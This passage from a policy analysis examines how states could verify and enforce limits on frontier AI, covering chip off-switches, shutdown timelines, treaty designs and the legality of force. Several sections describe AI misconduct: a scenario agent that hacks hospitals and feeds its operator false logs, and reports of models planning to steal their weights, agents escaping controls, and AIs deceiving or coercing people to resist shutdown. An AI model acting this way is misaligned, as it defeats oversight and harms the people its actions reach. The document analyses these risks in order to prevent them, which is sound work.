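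*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware that every party could examine, in case no single inspector is acceptable to all of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that international trust in the devices also has non-technical preconditions.

Sharing the keys to an off-switch doesn't remove the leverage it creates. If China held enough keys to renew the licences of all chips on its territory, the United States could not blackmail it, but also could not stop a Chinese project. Any switch that works against an unwilling government gives someone else power over that government. States can at most make the exposure mutual and limit what the switch affects, for example by exempting chips that run public services. For the exposure to be mutual, both countries' data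 centres would need chips with the same kind of lock, including Huawei's chips, and each country would have to let the other check how the locks were installed.

American legislation is heading in a different direction. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help find smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The House included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days of 9 December (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

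The chip industry had called such tracking potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Companies could meet the act's requirements with site inspections, formal declarations that all their chips are accounted for, or signals that reveal a chip's location.

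The plan, meanwhile, no longer includes an off-switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes an earlier version that would have had officials assess whether chips also needed kill switches or ways to reduce their performance. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) notes that by March 2026 the bill barred security mechanisms from affecting how chips function. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, states that nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch".

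Despite these limits, Beijing condemned the act and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the related measures would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line. If China buys fewer American chips, locks in those chips could affect less of its computing power. Huizenga's text also imposes nothing on chips inside the United States, whereas a joint off-switch would have to cover American data centres and give China some of their keys.

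## Could a shutdown be carried out in time?

A managed regime could probably stop an intelligence recursion that took a year, but it would probably act too late to stop one that took a few weeks. The United States would face an extra delay, because in late 2026 its officials had no quick and lawful way to cut the power to a data centre.

### The time budget

A shutdown has to fit within the breakout time, before a violation becomes unstoppable. States have to detect the violation, confirm it, decide what to do and act:

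detection + confirmation + decision + execution < breakout time

Suppose inspectors visit each site every 30 days, and a recursion begins just after they leave. They take 14 days to confirm what they find on the next visit, governments take 7 days to decide, and the site's operator takes 2 days to stop the chips. By then the recursion has run for 53 days. If it began at a random moment between visits, it would run for 38 days on average.

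These figures are illustrative, and some are optimistic. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still found that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations. At that pace, confirmation alone would take longer than the whole 53 days.

Allowing 30 days for detection also assumes that inspectors notice the violation on their first visit. According to Axios, Anthropic's automated monitoring caught half of the malicious behaviour in a set of simulated attacks, and only 8 of the 40 attacks every time. Those tests involved sabotage by AI, so they are only a rough guide to inspections. But if inspectors had a 50 percent chance of noticing a recursion on each monthly visit, they would need five visits to be at least 95 percent sure of catching it. The total could then reach 173 days.

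States could shorten the process in several ways.

| Arrangement | Detect | Confirm | Decide | Act | Longest time until the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inspections | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 2 days | 53 days |
| Weekly inspections | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days | 2 days | 30 days |
| Continuous monitoring | 1 day | 14 days | 7 days | 2 days | 24 days |
| Continuous monitoring with an automatic pause | 1 day | After the pause | After the pause | 2 days | 3 days |

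Better monitoring alone can't bring the total below 23 days, because confirming, deciding and acting take that long. An automatic pause saves much more time because the chips stop before governments investigate, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If one daily check in a thousand wrongly triggered a 21-day pause, about 2 percent of all monitored capacity would sit idle. The loss of compute would be modest, but the owner of a paused site might well suspect that a rival had caused the alarm on purpose.

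### How long a recursion might take

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They read David Abecassis of MIRI as fearing one that lasts days to weeks. Abecassis himself stresses that it is a short step from permitted uses, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a decisive advantage over other states.

Even if a recursion took a year, there might be much less than a year to stop it. The breakout time ends once copies of the AI have spread beyond reach or the project can defend itself, and either could happen well before superintelligence.

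The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in November 2026, largely because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts imply that the second milestone could follow the first within months. The update cites a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep accelerating progress. That year begins before AI research is fully automated, so a recursion in the strict sense would take up only part of it.

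The AI Futures Project's record is a reason to be cautious about exact dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but expects broader superintelligence to follow quickly once one exists. So these forecasters disagree more about when a recursion will begin than about whether it will be fast.

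Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to explain how AI progress could speed up. In the model, researchers' labour and the chips for their experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To discover better algorithms two to three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner. If better AI keeps adding labour, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

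If the number of chips stays the same, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore makes discovery ten times as fast, and a year of ordinary progress still takes about five weeks. A recursion that lasted only days would need far more labour, a way to manage with fewer experiments, or a starting point already close to superintelligence. Months seem more likely than days on this model, though nobody has tested it at such speeds.

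The faster the recursion runs, the more progress a project makes during a slow response. In 53 days, a project running at twice the ordinary pace makes about three and a half months of ordinary progress. At ten times the ordinary pace it makes 17 months of progress, and at fifty times it makes more than seven years.

Slow responses also weaken deterrence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a recursion will pass the point of no return within 53 days. Rivals could then stop at most 80 percent of bids, even with perfect monitoring and a perfect off-switch. In the earlier example, deterrence required them to stop 67 percent, so everything else would have to work 83 percent of the time.

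### Cutting the power in the United States

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper published in October 2026 (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examined the last step, execution, within a single country. It considered what would happen if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control, and found that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally.

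The scenario is deliberately moderate. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model's developer has no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates new login credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

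Colgan and colleagues list six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Its developer or the firm using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
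| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data centre companies | Officials have to reach many companies, and may lack suitable legal powers |
| Cut its grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

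According to the white paper, a court order is the realistic route if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and a grid disconnection is "at best a weak backstop". It lists five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware the AI is using, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, as it is designed to do. Backup power can also take over quickly. E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports that in 2024 a transmission fault in Virginia caused a voltage spike, and the controls at dozens of data centres automatically disconnected them from the grid and switched to backup power. If a utility cut off power to a rogue AI, it could trigger the same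 response.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is also poorly suited to disconnecting a customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) traces it to a 1935 law and describes it as authority over the temporary operation of the electricity system. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, says the law lets the Department of Energy order power plants or transmission lines to be connected temporarily during a war or an emergency.

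The department has already used emergency orders to deal with data centres, though not to shut them down. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that it issued six for two large grid operators between May and July 2026, some of them extensions of earlier orders. The latest let one operator make data centres switch to their own generators during heatwaves. The grid operators said they had not yet needed to use the authority that summer. Using it would have freed electricity for other customers while the data centres kept running.

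Proposals in Congress would not fill the gap, according to Colgan and colleagues, because they concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it unclear even who should decide. DW reports that under a plan from the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, the company would disable or slow the AI's technical processes, with no physical switch. According to an article from Lieu's office, incidents would have to be reported to a federal department within seven days, and the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. Congress might therefore not hear of a serious incident for nine days, two more than the example allows for the whole decision.

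The white paper does not cover international agreements, and its conclusions only partly apply to them. A declared site would be easier to find than the rented servers in the scenario, but the legal obstacles could be greater. Colgan and colleagues note that officials might quickly disregard such obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A request from Beijing to shut down a profitable American data centre, based on evidence that its owner disputed, would look much less like such an emergency, and the owner would probably go to court.

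### What a government could promise its rivals

A government that can't quickly shut down its own data centres could promise to report violations, admit inspectors, ask the company to pause and seek a court order, but it could not honestly promise to stop a project within two days. If the court case took 60 days, the total would rise from 53 days to 111, and rivals would have good reason to keep preparing sabotage.

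Voluntary shutdowns are an uncertain substitute. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn money. It says that when developers saw AI models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident and left the models online. The source is part of a campaign against building superintelligence, but the commercial pressure it describes is plausible and would be greater if a pause helped a foreign competitor.

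Companies can respond faster when they have settled the procedure beforehand. After some of its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI adopted its rule of pausing flagged agents within 30 minutes. It told Axios that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but if it is right, staff following the 30-minute rule would have had plenty of time to pause the agents.

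A government could pass a law allowing a large AI site to operate only if its owner had agreed to stop within hours of an official order and appeal afterwards. The duty to stop would have to cover the site's generators and chips as well as its grid connection. Other states would want to see the law and watch it work, since a court might still suspend an order. If only one country passed such a law, it would be offering its rivals a much faster shutdown than it could expect from them.

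### What a shutdown does not undo

Thieves, staff or the AI itself could copy a model long before anyone cut the power. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a model with a trillion 8-bit weights in about 13 minutes. MIRI's draft agreement would allow up to 16 H100 chips outside a declared site. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they could hold the whole model.

Sixteen chips could not run thousands of copies, so a shutdown would still remove most of the project's labour. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, and that the sites that can run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new hardware faster than officials can find it and order a shutdown.

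This is a reason to cut a site's outside connections as soon as a serious alarm sounds, even if deciding whether to cut the power takes longer. Cutting the connections would be easier at a declared site, where inspectors already monitor the cables, than at the rented servers in the Brown scenario. Copies sent out before the alarm would still exist.

Once an AI has spread around the world, the remaining options are extreme. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and specialised AI tools. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else, so an early shutdown would be worthwhile even if it meant several false alarms.

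Knowledge is even harder to take back. If the compute needed for a given capability normally falls to a third of its previous level each year, a project that spent 53 days progressing at ten times the ordinary pace could cut it to about a fifth, so a successor that would have needed 100,000 chips would need about 20,000. The researchers would remember at least some of what they had learned, and other countries might obtain it too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights.

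Even after a shutdown, a long violation would therefore leave the world closer to superintelligence than it was before the violation began. States would have to lower their limits on chips and look for smaller hidden sites, even if the original project never restarted.

### Hospitals, banks and other users

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most damaging response. It stops everything in the building, so a bank could lose its payment systems and a hospital its patient records because of an unrelated AI project. But delay can harm the same people. In the Brown scenario, the agent has already broken into hospitals and other organisations.

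Operators could limit the damage by stopping training and internal research first, while approved models continued to serve the public. This would work best if training and research ran on separate chips from public services. Otherwise, a company could tell inspectors that it was serving customers while it used the same models to continue a recursion. Hospitals and banks would also need a way to work without AI for as long as a site might stay closed after a confirmed violation, which could be much longer than a typical outage.

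A shutdown could endanger the electricity supply. When dozens of data centres disconnected from Virginia's grid at once, they surprised grid operators. If several sites, each using as much power as a city, stopped at the same moment, power stations would briefly produce far more electricity than customers were using. Data centre operators should therefore reduce the load in stages where they can, and governments should tell grid operators before ordering a shutdown.

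### Drills and partial shutdowns

Shutdown drills would be least disruptive at training clusters, where developers already save their progress regularly because faults often interrupt large runs. An operator could first halt one training job, then a building and eventually a whole site. Foreign observers could watch the site's power use fall and time each step from the first alarm. Drills on public services would need more care, so operators could begin with a small share of customers at quiet hours.

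As another partial test, based on the Department of Energy's orders, a grid operator could ask a data centre to switch to its own generators and time its response. This would test whether the operator could reach the right people, but the chips would keep running on generator power. A shutdown drill would also have to stop the generators or the chips.

States would need many drills to be confident that they could carry out a shutdown in time. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would take 59 successes in a row to lower that upper limit to 5 percent. The drills would also be weak evidence of how operators would respond to a surprise order if the operators knew the dates in advance.

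Drills cannot fully reproduce an owner who wants to keep going or an AI that resists. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, interfere with the computers that carry the order, or falsify the monitoring to hide a problem. Some drills should therefore require staff to shut down the site by hand, without relying on its network or monitoring screens.

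## Who would run the regime, and by what rules?

The United States and China would probably run any managed regime jointly, because either could wreck it by staying out. Each would also want a veto, which would let it block an official finding that it had cheated. Even under the most detailed draft agreement, the last resort against a superpower that cheats is for its rival to act alone, which is MAIM's starting point.

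Existing international bodies are poorly suited to running the regime. Chatham House, a British policy institute, finds that most of them cannot constrain states or companies. It also says that the United Nations lacks the necessary speed and technical capacity, and that seeking consensus there could weaken an AI agreement to the least that everyone will accept. States would therefore need a new body, and they failed to create a comparable one for nuclear energy in 1946.

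### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. They thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors at a national plant would have to judge the government's intentions. Under their plan, any national uranium mine would itself be a violation. The advisers also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

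Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in the new authority, which would own mines and plants on Soviet soil. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and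 Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Better rules might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States did not want to give up its own bombs in return for a promise. But the disputes over control, sequence and the veto would come up again in negotiations about AI.

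### Four designs

Daley describes the least demanding design, an agreement to give warning of large training runs without capping them. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, jointly controlled by the two governments, would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and its consequences. They would also need help from other countries that host chips.

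Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA it is modelled on, would promote the technology's benefits and guard against its dangers. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would test models and share their methods. Governments would turn these methods into common standards, and the agency would eventually audit data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to join by allowing only those with a certified system of regulation to import advanced chips. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 countries now belong to it. Building the AI institutions might likewise take years or decades, which is too slow if a recursion begins in 2027.

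Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body would track chips, monitor sites and propose rule changes, which either Council member could veto. The technical body could not withhold information from the two governments, and each government would also use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese.

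Fourth, states could pool their frontier compute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare such an "International Monopoly" with regimes based on non-proliferation or verification, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. In one version, an international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few sites, develop AI there and share the results among its members. It would begin with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. If members broke the rules, the organisation could restrict their access to its models and then to computing power. A vote by around 30 percent of the members could also shut down chips remotely.

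| | Warning agreement described by Daley | Agency and chip agreement proposed by Belfield | Halt drafted by Scher and colleagues | Pooled compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China, with help from states that host chips | States with AI safety institutes at first, then others | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Any willing states, ideally including both powers |
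| What they may do | Train any model, if they declare large runs and allow monitoring | Train frontier models under common safety standards | Use existing models, but not conduct large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Develop frontier AI only at the organisation's sites |
| Who inspects | Joint technical secretariat | National regulators, with the agency checking them | Technical body and the two powers' own services | The organisation and its members |
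| Who decides on a breach | The two governments, using definitions agreed beforehand | The agency, by certifying national systems | The United States and China, by consensus | Members, with more votes needed for harsher penalties |
| Enforcement | Consequences agreed beforehand | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, surrender of chips, and force as a last resort | Loss of models and compute, then off-switches, then strikes |
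| Leaving | Each side loses warning of the other's runs | Probable loss of chip imports | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large clusters | Loss of shared models, while others may disable any chips kept |

### Control and sequence

Pooling compute comes closest to the 1946 plan and would revive the dispute over control. The Coal and Steel Community's institutions were at work little more than two years after the French government proposed it, but its six members were all in the Western camp, and none of them thought the coal industry could give a neighbour permanent dominance. The United States would have to hand over far more compute than anyone else, and 12 of the pooling body's 40 members could shut down its chips. Under the halt, companies would still own their chips, but foreign inspectors would have continuing access to them. The warning agreement would interfere least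 and do least to stop a dangerous project.

The order of steps is hard to agree on because one side is ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, instead expects China to favour arms control because it is behind, and then to cheat while courts hold American companies to the rules. Gromyko and Baruch had similar fears. The side that is behind worries that an agreement will make the gap permanent, and the side that is ahead worries about giving up its lead for nothing.

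Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having both powers act at once. Each would have to list its large clusters and move them to declared sites within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. That is fairer than either proposal of 1946, but the starting positions would still be unequal, because the country with the best existing models could keep using them. Belfield also suggests a large AI project led by the United States and its allies, with agreements with adversaries left to the last phase. China would then be joining a system its rivals had already built, much as the Soviet Union would have done in 1946.

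### The veto

Under the draft halt, a party that suspects another of a violation first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. These deadlines are short enough to be useful even against a fast recursion. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory.

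Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so a good rule does not guarantee that states will use it. Still, an AI agreement could easily copy the rule and let either power demand an inspection without the other's consent.

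The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent either side from using them to harass the other. With so few inspections, inspectors would need good intelligence about where to go. By the earlier estimate, catching even a very large secret training run spread across many small sites would take 267 random visits a year.

If the Council can't agree on whether a breach occurred, any party with credible evidence may still take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each presumably veto any criticism of their own actions.

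For the two leading powers, this is MAIM with rules, but the rules would still be worth having. A state that attacks would have to say publicly what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop, so the victim would know who was responsible and how to end the attack. Informal sabotage gives the victim neither piece of information. The draft also forbids using an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

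The pooled design avoids a veto by letting a minority order a shutdown. Great powers would have trouble protecting their own projects under this rule, which is a good reason to expect them to refuse it. The Secure Chips Agreement avoids a vote on punishment because a country that lost its certification would automatically lose its chip imports. This would work against most countries but less well against China, which makes a growing share of its own chips.

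### Managing a race or stopping it

A regime could let AI development continue within limits enforced by deterrence. States would risk sabotage if they hid a project, started an intelligence recursion or moved much faster than the others. Alternatively, deterrence could enforce a halt, and any state that continued development would risk sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the first option for as long as the standoff lasts, while Scher and colleagues want the second, potentially for decades.

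Managing the race would require governments to give up much less than halting it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They also accept that it would create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, though fewer than they expect without a halt. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. If that is right, a regime could rely less on threats and more on verification, reporting and independent audits, which *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) considers possible.

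The best argument for a halt is that keeping rivals level does not make AI safe, since two countries could develop it at the same pace and both lose control of it. Scher and colleagues add that countries that plan to stop just before AI becomes dangerous may stop too late, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. They expect methods for controlling AI to work on weaker systems first, and then to face a single test on a system strong enough to take over if those methods fail.

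Some researchers hope that AI could do many years of safety research in one, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer but consider it an irresponsible gamble, because AI that is weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem. That seems a fair objection to relying on the plan, but it doesn't show that a halt would have to last for decades.

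The two approaches also give enforcers different amounts of time. A managed race allows every leading project to work close to the frontier, so a violator may need to go only slightly further. The draft halt caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute in a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer who obeyed the cap could match that run in a little over four years. If a ban on research slowed improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take more than 11 years. But other countries could use those years to catch up with the frozen frontier, and more governments would then be able to break out from it.

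Governments do not have to choose between the two approaches immediately, because supporters of either could back the first steps that Scher and colleagues propose. These are a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. This stage would closely resemble the warning agreement that Daley describes. Caps and research bans would come later. However, AI would keep improving while governments worked through the first steps.

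### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore has to apply to countries that never agreed to it.

In a separate post on these countries, MIRI recommends incentives to join the coalition. Members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would not import their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to help prohibited projects abroad, because even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a small programme.

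MIRI expects the chips that outsiders already own to wear out or become obsolete. But if an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while better algorithms made each remaining chip 1.5 times as useful, its effective computing power would still grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate of chip loss, it would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than 25 percent a year. Denying chips to outsiders would therefore not make up for a failed ban on research.

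Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

Many other countries might dislike the terms. Under the draft, the Council could amend the agreement without their votes, although it would have to invite them to a review conference every three years. Two governments can act faster than a hundred, but they would be asking the rest of the world to accept limits on a valuable technology without an equal say. Pooling compute would give smaller countries real power, so the United States and China would probably refuse it.

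### Is force against outsiders legal?

The UN Charter forbids the use or threat of force. The two main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on the right of self-defence and argue that it may require acting before superintelligence exists. They say they are not experts in international law, and this part of their case is weak.

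Many governments accept that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack. The traditional test, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the burning of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a need that is immediate and overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in several months is unlikely to meet that test. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was intended to prevent a future threat. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 as a precedent, but although those strikes show that states sometimes use force against future threats, they do not make it lawful.

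A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't joined it. The members could promise not to punish each other for attacking an outsider's data centre, but that promise wouldn't bind the outsider or its allies. Members would find it harder to object to action on their own territory because they had accepted the rules in advance, though a government could try to withdraw its consent once it became the target.

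The Security Council offers a safer route. It can authorise force if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. If the United States and China agreed that an outsider's project was dangerous, only Britain, France or Russia could block action with a veto. This might work against a smaller country, but the Council could not authorise force against the United States or China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, because each has a veto.

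The ban on threats is awkward for MAIM as a whole. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government that publicly promised to bomb a rival's data centre might therefore break the law just by making the promise. Export controls and refusals to trade are much easier to defend, and a regime that relied on them first would probably attract more members.

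### How the regime would end

A country could leave the halt with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. They mention stronger options, including giving countries off-switches in each other's clusters and placing important hardware in third countries, but leave them out of the draft.

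The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and broadly agree that their methods will work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to do the work cautiously. The Council would have to agree that these conditions had been met, so either power could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

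The veto could also weaken the halt. If a discovery made smaller training runs dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. A government that wanted looser limits could restore the old ones by withholding approval. It would be safer to keep emergency changes in force until both powers agreed to remove them.

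Hendrycks and colleagues expect their standoff to end in slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe similar final stages, so the two groups differ more about the years before superintelligence than about how to build it. Both plans would need the United States and China to trust a joint project with a technology that each had been prepared to stop the other from building by sabotage. The two countries would have to agree how to divide the benefits before the work began, because a country that hosted a working superintelligence would have much less reason to bargain.

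## Would the regime stay stable?

A managed regime could probably survive false alarms if governments check each alarm twice and can pause a project without attacking it. It would be harder to keep the leading state in the regime, or to keep the regime effective for more than a few years as AI gets cheaper to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM can discourage dangerous projects without escalation "if carefully maintained". Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could maintain it carefully enough, and for how long.

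### False alarms

Suppose that inspectors review 10,000 AI projects, 100 of which break the rules. Monitoring catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of compliant projects. Inspectors would then raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, because far more projects comply than break the rules.

A second check of the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first.

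| Method | Violations flagged, out of 100 | Compliant projects flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Two checks with a common weakness | 90 | 101 | 47% |

With the second check, five more violations go undetected and confirming an alarm takes longer. The bottom row assumes that half of the false alarms have a cause that also makes the second check wrong, such as a forged document or a flaw in software that both teams use, and this removes most of the benefit.

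There would be far fewer than 10,000 large projects to review. If there were 200 a year, one check would produce about four false alarms annually, while two independent checks would produce one roughly every 13 years.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common cheating is. If deterrence worked so well that only one project in 1,000 broke the rules, fewer than 5 percent of alarms from a single check would be real, and officials might stop taking them seriously. In a tense period, a government might assume that one project in ten was cheating. It would then judge the same alarm 84 percent likely to be real, even though neither the project nor the monitoring had changed.

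### From an alarm to an attack

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first when tension is high. In a nuclear crisis, that pressure comes mainly from the fear of losing one's weapons before using them. A state under MAIM has less reason for that fear, because destroying its data centres would leave its missiles and cyber units intact. This would change if armed forces ran their defences on the chips in those data centres.

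*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments could not punish a rival that had already won. Under MAIM, they would therefore worry more about running out of time.

The illustrative values used earlier suggest how a government might respond to an alarm. The government values peace at 20 and a rival's successful bid at −100. Attacking the rival is worth −20 whether or not the rival was cheating, because of the conflict that follows. Assume that a real bid has an even chance of succeeding if nobody acts. If the alarm is real with probability p, waiting is worth 20 − 60p, so attacking becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.67.

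After a single alarm, a calm government would put p at 0.32 and wait, but a government that was already suspicious and had put p at 0.1 before the alarm would raise it to 0.84 and attack.

Suppose that a joint off-switch could reliably pause the suspected project, with a loss of 5 to the government that asked for it. Pausing would be better than waiting once p passed 0.08, and better than attacking at any p. The calm government and the suspicious one would both choose the pause, and inspectors could do the second check while the chips were idle.

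A joint switch also lets officials ask the suspect for an explanation immediately, and turn the chips back on if they shut them off by mistake. A government planning sabotage can't ask for an explanation that might show its suspicion was wrong, because asking would warn its rival and give it time to copy the model or protect the site.

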